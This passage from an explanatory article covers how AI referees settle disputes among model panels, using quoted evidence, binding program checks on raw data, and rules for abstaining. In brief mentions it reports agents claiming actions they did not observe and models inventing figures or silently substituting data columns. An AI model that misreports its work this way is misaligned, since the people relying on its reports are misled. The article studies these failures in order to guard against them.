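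The 27B judge also lost points by declining to decide. One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the incident and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had. The 27B judge declined because no passage linked the named men to the event. The instructions required evidence for the whole claim, so the 27B judge had followed them more literally than the 9B judge.

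This result is only weak evidence that larger models make worse referees, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the instructions with the 9B model and ran all the models in compressed form with reasoning switched off. It does show that referees with the same evidence can reach different verdicts because they demand different amounts of proof.

Most rejections came from the auditor. In the 9B tribunal, the two proposing models put forward 388 findings, and the auditor and the program's rules together admitted 208. Of the other 180, the auditor classified 129 as establishing nothing either way and 27 as showing the opposite of what the proposer had said.

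The program's rules blocked the remaining 24, and such rules can be too strict. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, while three passages gave figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. In one version of the tribunal, both proposers and the auditor agreed that the passages refuted the claim. The program rejected their finding because the claim didn't state a time period, which the program required for numerical comparisons. All six versions of the tribunal abstained on this claim, although three single judges had refuted it.

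The tribunal did worst on the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, labelling none correctly, while the 9B judge got seven right. The tribunal can return "conflicting" only if the auditor accepts at least one finding on each side. If the auditor rejects the only finding on one side, the accepted evidence looks unanimous. Only two of the 958 verdicts issued by the six versions were "conflicting". This matters for a tiebreaker because disagreement among the sources may be what split the panel.

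Even with evidence attached, the outcome still depended a lot on how the auditor interpreted it. Changing the auditor had a much larger effect than changing the models that proposed the quotations. Versions with the same auditor reached the same result on 85 to 95% of the claims, while versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes did so on only 72 to 75%.

Using an auditor from another developer did not make the errors more independent either. The 27B judge and Google's Gemma 4 31B tended to err on the same claims, more so than the two Qwen judges did. A designer who wants a referee that makes different errors therefore has to measure how much the models' errors overlap.

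Pavlíček and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the tribunal's verdict when there was one and the 9B judge's label otherwise. This produced 195 correct labels, almost the same number as asking the judge five times, at a similar cost. The tribunal's verdicts overturned seven labels that the judge had got right. The tribunal's main advantage over a vote is that it leaves quotations for a person to inspect.

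### When a real quotation is about something else

Those quotations don't always justify the verdict. In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages and left only notes written for other claims. The 9B tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. One of these claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story gave its source as "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted this against the claim, and the auditor accepted it as proof that the claim came from a prank website. The program accepted the quotation because it was genuine.

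The 27B auditor rejected this quotation, and most people would too. In a specialist field, a mismatch can be much harder to see. A trial may have tested the right drug in patients with a different stage of the disease, or a court may have interpreted a clause that the legislature has since changed. The wording of the passage may still fit the claim perfectly, so the referee has to know which differences matter to notice the problem.

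Two accurate quotations can even support opposite answers. Suppose someone claims that another hospital cut its 30-day readmission rate by at least 1.5 percentage points. One side quotes the hospital's annual report: "Unplanned readmissions fell from 11.2% to 9.1%." The other side quotes the next line: "Total readmissions fell from 13.4% to 12.9%." The first is a fall of 2.1 points, which supports the claim, and the second is a fall of 0.5, which contradicts it. Both statements can be true if planned readmissions, such as those for scheduled treatments, became more common.

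A referee that checks the quotations will find both in the report, and each supports the side that cited it. The dispute is about which rate the claim refers to. Someone who works with hospital statistics would know that many readmission measures leave out planned returns, and would check which definition the claim uses. A referee without that knowledge should record the claim as unsettled until someone supplies the definition.

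### Which source to trust

The referee must also decide how far to trust each source. In the revenue example, the draft did contain the 100 million figure, so the referee had to apply the rule that a final report replaces a draft. VeriHarness supplies some rules of this kind as short written instructions, such as which source takes precedence when two disagree. Without them, Claude's score on the banking, law and consulting tasks fell from 47.5 to 42.0. A single attempt scored 35.8, so nearly half of the system's gain on these tasks depended on these instructions about what to check and correct.

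Faria and colleagues assign numbers to such preferences. For an exact figure, their system gives a table a weight of 0.55 and a chart only 0.05, because people and models often read charts imprecisely. For a statement about causes, running text gets 0.75. They chose the weights by hand. The weights changed which kind of source prevailed in about half of the contested decisions, but removing them lowered the share of exactly correct answers only from 59.2% to 58.5%.

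Such weighting doesn't help if the preferred source is wrong. An answer copied from a misprinted table will pass every check against that table. Faria and colleagues warn that a passing verdict means the cited evidence supports the answer, not that the answer is true. Ahuja and colleagues found that even among the values clinicians had recorded for their test, 0.8% contradicted the page they cited.

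### What neither side cites

A model that has to defend an answer will probably cite the passages that favour it. In the readmission example, the first side could quote the line about unplanned readmissions and leave out the next one. If the other side missed the omitted line, the referee would see one accurate quotation and nothing against it. Checking the quotation more carefully would not help, since the problem is in a line that neither side quoted.

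A designer can make the referee look beyond the citations. The auditor in Pavlíček and colleagues' tribunal must assess every passage it receives, including those that neither side quoted, and note any exceptions. VeriHarness includes instructions to look for documents that no attempt opened and for governing clauses that no attempt cited. In EviSearch, an agent that reports a value as missing must list the pages it read. None of the three studies measured how well these precautions work against a party that leaves out unfavourable passages.

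All of them are also easier to apply to a fixed set of files. The referee can quickly read eight short passages in full, but a question about a drug may involve hundreds of papers. The referee would then have to search for evidence itself, and would need some idea of what to look for, such as a later and larger trial or a published correction. An expert often knows that such a document exists before searching for it.

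In other disputes, there may be no document to cite. The first hospital's reports may not mention the 100 rows that C calls duplicates, and a report that repeats the 11.0% rate would just carry over any mistake in the file, so the evidence for that claim is the file itself.

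## Having a program check the claim against raw data

A program can search the hospital file for repeated rows in under a second and calculate the readmission rate with and without them. Anyone can reproduce these figures, so the referee doesn't have to rely on A, B or C for them.

### The division of labour

The controller, the program that runs the check, is ordinary code, not a language model, and always returns the same result for the same check on the same data. The models state the claim precisely, propose a test and write the query that tells a database what to select and count. The controller runs the query on an unaltered copy of the data. The referee must accept the result, even if the whole panel disagrees with it, and decides only what the result leaves open.

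Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, explain why the program's result should be binding. They count a check as verification only if it comes from a different component than the one that did the work and a controller enforces the verdict. A model can ignore a verdict given only as advice. In their pilot, a small model was given questions that each required four facts in sequence. Without checks, it answered none of ten questions and kept going until it reached a limit on steps or text. With checks and no separate planning stage, it answered eight and declined two. Program checks, which took almost no resources to run, made eight of the nine corrections. But the pilot had only 47 runs, and it doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of other controls on the model's loop.

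Other recent systems apply the same principle to particular kinds of claim. In *VeriGraph* (2026), a data-analysis agent can link a claim only to a result it has computed, and the software rejects any other link. This blocks invented figures, although a model still scores whether the claims answer the question. *Gamma* (2026) describes a robot whose agents sometimes report actions they have not seen happen. Each report takes effect only after passing a check, which can also correct the report, reject it, or hold it and retest it when new evidence arrives. In one case, an agent recorded a stroke as clockwise, but the check found that 61 of the 65 points on the drawn line bulged the other way.

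Somebody still has to decide which parts of a claim a program can settle. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline in microseconds by counting the business days between two dates, but whether a conflict was material is a matter of judgment. The paper finds that models can't reliably tell which conditions code can check and which need judgment. Some models send too much to a judge, which costs money, and others leave too much to code, which then misses violations.

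### From a claim to a query

To test a claim, the models first break it into five parts: the quantity to calculate, the population it covers, the filter that selects the relevant records, the comparison that makes the claim true, and the tolerance, which is how far the figure may be off. The rest of the procedure is short:

```
claim = quantity, population, filter, comparison, tolerance
query = translate(claim)
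each side accepts the query or files its own
lock all filed queries

for each filed query:
    if the data lack something it needs: result = not testable
    otherwise run it on a read-only copy of the data
        if the comparison holds within the tolerance: result = confirmed
        otherwise: result = refuted

if all results match: return that result
otherwise: return not testable, with each query and its figure
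```

The controller locks the queries before it runs any of them, so neither side can try several and submit the one with the most convenient result. If two queries lead to different verdicts, the controller reports both figures rather than choosing between them, and the difference between the queries shows what the two sides disagree about.

### The readmission check

In the hospital case, the five parts are as follows:

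| Part | Readmission claim |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of discharged patients who are back in hospital within 30 days |
| Population | All patients in the file |
| Filter | Before the new procedure, and after it |
| Comparison | Rate before minus rate after is at least 1.5 percentage points |
| Tolerance | None, using unrounded rates |

A and B file a query that counts every row, while C files one that counts each patient number once. The controller finds 100 rows in the later period that repeat a patient number and none in the earlier period. The claim is true if the repeated rows are counted, because the rate then fell by 2.0 points, but false if they are excluded, because it then fell by 0.4 points.

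The search has to cover both periods. If the earlier period also contained 100 repeated rows for patients who were not readmitted, removing them would raise the earlier rate from 13.0% to 14.4%. The fall would then be 1.9 points, and the claim would be true again.

Both sides can now agree on the arithmetic, and the remaining dispute is whether the 100 rows are errors. A further query can narrow it by comparing admission dates. If a repeated row has the same patient number and admission date, somebody probably entered one stay twice. If only the patient number matches, the row may record a second stay.

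| What the repeated rows share | What the claim counts | Fall in the rate | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and admission date (one stay entered twice) | Patients or stays | 0.4 points | False |
| Patient only (a second stay) | Stays | 2.0 points | True |
| Patient only (a second stay) | Patients | 0.4 points | False |

The program counted the rows that repeat a patient number, checked whether their dates match and calculated the rate under each reading. It can't determine which reading is right. Readmission measures may count stays or patients, and someone who works with them would know which one the hospital uses. Matching dates don't prove that a row is a duplicate either, because a patient can be admitted twice in one day.

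The dates could also show that a second stay began within 30 days of the first discharge, which would be a readmission, even though the file records none. Either the file is wrong or it leaves out planned returns, and the referee would again have to ask the hospital which.

### How well models test claims on large databases

The hospital file has 1,800 rows, few enough for a person to look through. In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) tested models on databases too large for anyone to read in full. They generated 53,368 claims about 80 real databases, in fields from health care to sport, with an average of 4.6 million records behind each claim. A model could query the database up to 20 times, then had to judge the claim true, false or impossible to settle from the data.

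Of 30 models, 17 scored below 55% on a test set with equal numbers of the three kinds of claim. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 82.7%. Without access to the database, it scored 36.7%, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing, so almost all of its advantage over guessing came from the queries. Most of the models tested were small or inexpensive, and the strongest current ones would probably score higher.

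Nearly all the queries from the best models ran without an error, including 93% of GPT-5 mini's and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Theologitis and colleagues conclude that the stronger models fail in how they compose their queries, not in the syntax. A controller can reject a query that doesn't run, but it would execute one that runs but is badly composed, and return a wrong answer.

The models also had trouble with claims that the data could not settle. One such claim was that most families in a certain town home-school their children, but the database had no information on home schooling. GPT-5 mini called 22% of these claims true or false. Some open models instead marked decidable claims as undecidable, and one Qwen3 model did this for about half of them. A controller can return "not testable" if a query needs a column that doesn't exist, but not if the model has substituted a similar column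 without reporting it.

### When the referee reads the result but makes the decision

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judge models access to web search and code execution. The judges had to pick the better of two answers, and the tools' results were not binding. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
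|---|---|---|---|
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | Judge with detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |

On the programming tasks, the judges without tools did worse than chance. The wrong solutions came from GPT-4 and the right ones from an existing collection, and the judges tended to prefer GPT-4's. Running the code mostly overcame this preference, which is encouraging for a tiebreaker model that might otherwise choose by style.

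The tools didn't help everywhere. On hard school mathematics, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and a judge with detailed instructions and no tools did better. On simple programming tasks, where the judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 of the system's mistakes by hand and found that the model had chosen the wrong tool in nine of them.

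The verifier in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) is a model that reads another model's explanation and verdict on a claim about a table. It can catch contradictions between the explanation and the verdict, but its approval is still one model's judgment.

A model referee's contribution also depends on the question it gets. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) compared how model judges and an exact check assessed explanations of why a rule system had denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone rules out admission, but the explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family acted on that explanation, it would reduce its assets, reapply and be denied again because of the home.

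A program can work out exactly whether any change to the facts an explanation cites would reverse the decision. Three models rated the same explanations from 1 to 5, once for whether the reasons were correct and once for whether acting on them would work. Arunkumar used AUROC to measure how well each rating separated the explanations that worked from those that didn't. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen explanation that works is rated higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

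| Judge | Are the reasons correct? | Would acting on them work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Asking the judges whether an explanation was correct was nearly useless because a true reason is often not the only one. The judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for correctness. Asking about the outcome worked very well with two of the judges but not with the third, and Arunkumar needed the exact check to find out which judges were good enough.

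In the hospital dispute, C could likewise be right that the file contains duplicates, but the claim would still be true if there were 34 or fewer. The referee should therefore ask for the rate without the disputed rows, as well as whether any rows are duplicates.

### When the query doesn't match the claim

A controller runs whatever query it receives, so a wrong translation gives a wrong result that the referee can't overrule. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, show how much accurate translation matters when a program breaks ties. Their system judges whether the conclusion of a short argument follows from its two premises, however absurd the premises are. Five combinations of models and prompts vote. If they split 3 to 2, a model translates the argument into logical formulas, and a program called Z3 checks whether the argument is valid.

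Of 960 arguments, 76 produced such a split. Z3 overruled the majority on 30 of them and was right on 19, which raised the system's overall accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. All 11 mistakes came from the translation. For example, "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass, but the model translated it to mean that none are.

In all 11 cases, Z3 labeled a valid argument invalid. A bad translation can easily make a valid argument invalid but will rarely make an invalid one valid. The published scores imply that Z3 changed the verdict to "valid" about 5 times, always correctly, and to "invalid" about 25 times, of which only 14 were correct. A designer might therefore require the referee to follow Z3 only when its verdict is "valid", at least until the translations improve.

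Akinfaderin and Diallo also tested a version in which Z3 could overrule any majority, not just a narrow one. Accuracy fell to 74.1%. Even a check that never makes a logical mistake can lower accuracy a lot if the translation is unreliable and the check can overrule the panel on cases the panel already gets right.

Translation into database queries has similar problems. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites an analysis of 4,602 wrong queries in which misreadings of the question or the database made up 36.1% of the errors on BIRD, a widely used collection of questions with matching queries. These errors are hard to notice. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 could repair nearly all of its queries that failed for reasons other than a timeout, but self-correction did not fix queries that ran and answered a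 different question.

People make these mistakes too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of those they checked in another collection, Spider 2.0-Snow. In one example, the query swapped latitude and longitude. In another, the question was about grades 1 through 12, but the query used a column for K-12, which also includes kindergarten.

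Theologitis and colleagues built their claims from BIRD's questions and answers, so errors in BIRD can carry over to their labels. Their own illustration has the K-12 problem, because the original question is about grades 1 through 12 while the claim derived from its answer is about K-12. The query can match only one of the two. They drew their test claims from a subset of BIRD that other researchers had partly cleaned up, but the scores may still count some correct verdicts as mistakes.

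Having both sides accept the query guards against translation errors because each side has a reason to look for errors that hurt its case. In the hospital dispute, C would object to a query that counted every row. But if both sides misread the claim in the same way, they will both accept the wrong query.

### Wrong or altered data

The controller should read the original file, not a copy that a model on the panel has worked on, because the model may have removed rows or filled in blanks. The hospital can record a fingerprint of the file when it exports the data, and the controller can check that its copy has the same fingerprint. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the export, but the hospital may still have recorded something wrongly.

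*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) studies data agents whose tools return corrupted results without warning. In one protocol, a second run of the agent receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and must check it against the source data. The paper notes that the first answer can focus this check but can also anchor the second run, keeping it too close to that answer. A controller isn't prone to anchoring, but the models that write its queries may be. To avoid this, they could write the queries before seeing one another's answers.

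### Definitions that the data don't contain

Even with accurate data, a query can't be right if nobody has said what the words in the claim mean. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, measured this with 1,066 questions from business records, almost all of which depended on internal rules, such as how a company defines a metric. On a sample of 212 questions, they compared Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, with human experts:

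| Information available besides the database structure | Claude Code | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Question and a long document with the rules | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Question and the relevant rules picked out | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Without the rules, even the experts got only a third of the queries right. Picking out the relevant rules solved most of the problem for them but not for Claude Code, which still had to turn the rules into long, complicated queries. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better. The experts' results are more useful for a referee because they suggest that the two sides should agree on definitions before anyone writes a query.

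An organisation can also write its definitions down once and have a program apply them. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), the model interprets the question but can't name a table or column or write any part of the query. A program builds the query from approved definitions. The paper cites a study by the software company dbt in which a related method answered 72.7% of questions correctly, compared with 64.5% when a model wrote the queries directly. That method handled only the questions its definitions covered. A hospital could use an approved definition of "30-day readmission" to settle whether to count patients or stays.

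### Claims about causes

The hospital claim is only that the rate was lower after the new procedure than before it. The same query would not be enough to check a claim that the procedure had lowered the rate.

Suppose 20% of patients over 65 and 6% of younger patients return within 30 days, both before and after the change. If half the patients were over 65 before the change, the overall rate would be 13.0%. If only about 36% were over 65 afterwards, the rate would be 11.0%. The overall rate would have fallen by 2.0 points even though the procedure had made no difference to either group.

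If the file lists ages, the controller could check whether age explains the fall by comparing the rates within each age group. It can't check differences the file doesn't record, such as how ill the patients were or whether another hospital had opened nearby. A query can refute the premise of a causal claim, for example by showing that the rate never fell. To confirm the claim, the hospital would need something like a trial that randomly assigned patients to the new procedure, or good reasons to think that nothing else relevant had changed. The controller should return "not testable" for the causal part and report the fall separately.

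### When the check itself is faulty

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems graded solely by a program. A model reads a bug report from real software and writes a fix, then the program runs tests on it. If any test fails, the fix counts as wrong. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 of these problems and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One problem's tests covered three issues, but its description covered only one. The remaining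 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one reason a model might fail. The percentage therefore doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. But the 82 faulty problems among the 138 already make up 16% of all 500 problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the new set's tasks are also broken. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose this label more often than any other for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision.

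A second check can sometimes expose such a fault. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which a program coordinates six model roles that extract claims, write checks, run them and review the evidence. In its case study, a benchmark had rewarded software that violated a condition stated in the task. The system saved an example that anyone could run to see the violation. A controller that saves its queries and results gives the losing side the same chance to show that a check was wrong.

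The check for duplicates in the hospital file could be too strict or too loose. If it requires two rows to match in every column, one misspelled name will hide a duplicate, and the controller may wrongly confirm the claim. If it compares only patient numbers, it will count a patient's second stay as a duplicate, and the controller may wrongly refute the claim. Before the result becomes binding, the designer can run the check on a test file that contains known duplicates, some with spelling mistakes, and known second stays.

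## When the referee should decline to decide

Even a well-tested check leaves some disputes unresolved, such as whether the hospital's readmission measure counts patients or stays. The referee could guess, or abstain and pass the question to someone who knows.

### The cost of an error and the cost of an expert

Abstaining has a cost too, because an expert's time is expensive and the answer arrives later. The referee should abstain when the chance of a wrong verdict, multiplied by what a wrong verdict costs, exceeds the cost of sending the case to an expert:

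e × L > R

The referee should abstain when eL > R, where e is its chance of error, L is the cost of a wrong verdict and R is the cost of a referral. If an expert review costs $100 and a wrong verdict costs $2,000, the referee should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 5%. This assumes that the expert is always right. If the expert is wrong with probability x, a referral reduces the chance of error by only e − x, so e − x replaces e in the rule.

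Wrongly accepting a claim often costs more than wrongly rejecting it. Suppose other hospitals will adopt the discharge procedure if the referee accepts the claim. Accepting a false claim would cost $50,000, rejecting a true one would cost $5,000, and an expert review costs $500. The referee should then accept the claim only if it is more than 99% likely to be true, reject it only if it is less than 10% likely, and otherwise send it to an expert.

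When the referee refers a disagreement to someone else, it can save that person time by reporting what information is missing. A hospital statistician can answer "Does the measure count patients or stays?" in a minute, but would have to start from the beginning if told only that the disagreement was unsettled.

### An example with 200 disputes

Suppose a panel produces 200 disputes. A program can settle 90 of them with 97% accuracy, and cited evidence can settle another 60 with 80% accuracy. For the last 50, the referee has neither, and its guesses are right 55% of the time.

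| How the referee decides | Disputes | Expected errors | Refer if one error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 90 | 2.7 | 33 reviews |
| Cited evidence | 60 | 12.0 | 5 reviews |
| Guess | 50 | 22.5 | 2.2 reviews |

If the referee decides all 200 cases, it makes about 37 errors (18.6%). If it refers the last 50 for review, about 15 errors remain among its 150 verdicts (9.8%). The last column is another form of the abstention rule, since at an error rate of 45%, it takes 2.2 reviews on average to prevent one error.

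Whether the referee should also refer the 60 evidence cases depends on the cost of an error. If an error costs as much as ten reviews and the experts are always right, the totals are as follows:

| Policy | Errors | Reviews | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide everything | 37.2 | 0 | 372 |
| Refer the guesses | 14.7 | 50 | 197 |
| Refer the guesses and the evidence cases | 2.7 | 110 | 137 |
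| Refer everything | 0 | 200 | 200 |

If errors are weighted this heavily, the referee should decide only the cases that the program can settle. If an error is only as bad as three reviews, the referee should refer only the 50 guesses.

A low error rate among decided cases can mislead on its own, because a referee can always lower it by deciding fewer cases. A referee that decided only the 90 program cases would be wrong on 3% of them but would leave 55% of all cases to experts. Designers should therefore report the share of cases decided alongside the error rate.

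In this example we know the error rates in advance, but in practice the designer needs a signal that separates safe cases from risky ones.

### Why disagreement is a poor trigger

Disagreement within the panel is the most obvious signal that a claim needs an expert, but it is an imperfect one. A system that relied on it alone would send the expert some claims that a program could settle, and would accept any mistake that the whole panel made.

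In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured the second problem. They took true claims from FEVER, a collection of factual statements with supporting evidence, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families judged the claims without references. If a claim went on to a grounded check, the same three models judged it again with a trusted reference.

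For claims about numbers, the policies they compared had these results on 150 true and 150 false claims, averaged over ten ways of dividing the data:

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Grounded calls to a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no checks | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check claims the judges disagree on | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Check claims picked at random | 21.2% | 79.2% | 454 |
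| Check every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check everything | 0% | 100% | 900 |

The three judges unanimously accepted 20.1% of the false claims, and checking only disagreements caught none of those errors. On numbers, this method did about as well as checking claims picked at random. On changed names, it did better, accepting 3.5% of the false claims compared with 7.4% for random picking, but that 3.5% again consisted of claims all three judges had accepted.

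JuryProbe estimates how much a panel's agreement is worth before anyone relies on it. The designer gives the panel claims known to be false and records which ones each judge accepts. The first measure is the average correlation between the judges' mistakes, which is high when they accept the same false claims. The second is how often all the judges accept a false claim, divided by how often they would if their mistakes were independent. For example, if three judges each accept 40% of the false claims, all three would accept 6.4% of them by chance. If all three actually accept 20%, the ratio is about 3.1.

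Zhou and Lin treat a panel as high-risk if the correlation exceeds 0.15, the ratio exceeds 1.5, and a shuffling test shows that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. They then send every claim that a high-risk panel accepts to the grounded check. The label applies to a panel and a kind of claim, so the method can't identify which agreements hide an error. For a flagged panel, the method is the same as checking every accepted claim, so its contribution is to decide whether that is needed.

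On false claims that contradicted themselves, the rule left the panel's verdicts alone in all ten divisions of the data. This saved about 85 references per 300 claims but raised the share of false claims accepted from 0.9% to 1.3%. Checking every claim raised that share to 13.8%, because the judges with references accepted many self-contradictory claims that the panel had rejected without them.

Zhou and Lin constructed those claims themselves and don't establish that any panel is safe to trust on naturally occurring ones. Larger models didn't remove the problem either. The three small judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false scientific claims, while a panel of larger models from the same three families unanimously accepted 21.

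The results with grounded checks also depend on good references. When a simple keyword search supplied the references for the scientific claims, the small panel still accepted fewer false claims (2.1% instead of 21.1%), but it also accepted fewer true ones (32.6% instead of 59.5%). The label can also go out of date. A panel that the rule had left unchecked accepted up to 42.9% of the false claims once the type of false claim changed. Zhou and Lin recommend repeating the measurement regularly with new labelled claims, and they offer no formal guarantee.

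### Setting a limit on the error rate

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a guarantee and bases abstention on the judge's own uncertainty. The judge reads a question and one proposed answer, then replies "True" or "False". The method measures uncertainty from the probabilities the judge gives to these two words, so 99% against 1% counts as confident and 55% against 45% as uncertain.

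If the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise, the program runs a web search, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The new verdict stands if the uncertainty is now below a second threshold; otherwise, the judge abstains. In one case, a judge without search results approved the answer that Chad has a plain green flag. With the results, it rejected the answer because the flag was Libya's.

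To set the thresholds, the designer chooses a maximum error rate, such as 20%, and runs the judge on questions with known answers. The program tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that lets the judge decide the most cases while a cautious upper estimate of its error rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound, stays under the limit. The program uses this bound because the observed error rate in a small sample can be low by chance. If a judge makes 5 errors in 100 decided cases, its observed error rate is 5%, but the bound at 95% confidence is about 10.2%. Even a judge with no errors needs 59 decided cases before the bound falls below 5%.

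Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on four sets of questions, and the average error rate stayed at or below the limit every time. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a limit of 20%, the judge could decide these shares of the cases:

| Questions | Without web search | With web search | With web search, stricter thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59% | 100% | 93% |
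| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA (several facts in a row) | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open (search-engine questions) | 7% | 82% | 5% |

The search results may not explain the whole gain. On HotpotQA, the published table gives 57% for a version that used the second prompt with the search results left blank, although the paper's text says no version without search exceeded 7%. A limit of 20% is also generous for a specialist claim. With a limit of 5%, the same judge could decide 12% of the TriviaQA cases and almost none of the others.

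The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The labelled cases are independent draws from the same kind of cases that the judge will meet in use.
- The designer fixes the thresholds before looking at the labelled cases.
- The task, the model that answers and the judge all stay the same.
- The quality of the search results doesn't change enough to affect the judge's error rate.

The main experiments break the second assumption because the program picks the best thresholds by searching the same labelled cases. The last column of the table corrects for this very cautiously, and Badshah and colleagues expect the true figures to be closer to the uncorrected ones. They also tested the fourth assumption by repeating the web searches about three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed under their limits.

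The labels also have to be right. In the main experiments, another model produced them by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so any labeling mistakes carry over to the measured error rates.

The first assumption is the hardest for a tiebreaker to meet. These judges marked single answers to ordinary questions, while a referee sees only the questions that split the panel, which tend to be harder. Thresholds set on ordinary questions would therefore let too many wrong verdicts through. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all accepted verdicts. Suppose the majority is right in 90% of the cases a referee decides, and the referee errs in 5% of those cases and 60% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 10.5%, which is within a limit of 15%, even though it gets most of the cases where the minority is right wrong.

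### Judges that pick a side anyway

A confident referee may have good reason to abstain, because the evidence can conflict. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that rules for abstaining, starting with Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, treat uncertainty about the answer as the reason to withhold it. These rules can miss cases where a judge is sure of one side but the evidence supports both.

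One of the test claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The fact-checkers had labelled the evidence conflicting. A panel of three models returned "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu used 150 claims with this label from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that human annotators had checked. The judges received the annotators' evidence, so both sides were in front of them. They could answer that it supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The instructions listed four situations that call for "conflicting", gave three examples and told the judges not to reduce such cases to "refutes". In a second run, Xu only named the four labels and explained each in a few words. The judges picked a side this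 often:

| Judge | Instructions that favour "conflicting" | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% |

Clear instructions help a lot, but judges still decide many cases when they should decline. They also picked a side on 9 to 29% of the claims labelled as having too little evidence.

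Two of the four judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. In a new conversation, Xu asked only whether the evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with a quotation for each side, on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had picked a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. The probe was too unreliable to draw conclusions about the other two judges.

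When GPT-5.6 Terra had to list the evidence for and against a claim before deciding, it picked a side on 18% of the claims with conflicting evidence, down from 29%. But it also labelled one-sided evidence as conflicting 20% of the time, up from 9%. The change removed 17 errors and added 11.

A confidence threshold would not have solved the problem either. When the panel of three wrongly picked a side, its average confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 for its correct verdicts on one-sided claims. Any threshold that removed most of the errors would also have removed many correct verdicts.

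Xu then tried a rule-based veto. A separate model splits the claim into parts and labels the evidence for each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. If any part is mixed, a program changes a verdict of "supports" or "refutes" to "conflicting". The rule is fixed, but it still depends on labels from a model.

The panel had picked a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, and the veto caught 13 of these. It also flagged 21 of 100 one-sided claims. The published accuracy on the one-sided claims fell from 78% to 65%, which implies that the veto replaced 13 correct verdicts with "conflicting". A simpler rule did about as well without the extra model. When the panel picked a side only if none of its three members had answered "conflicting", it made 15 errors on the conflicting claims, the same as with the veto, and was 67% accurate on the one-sided ones.

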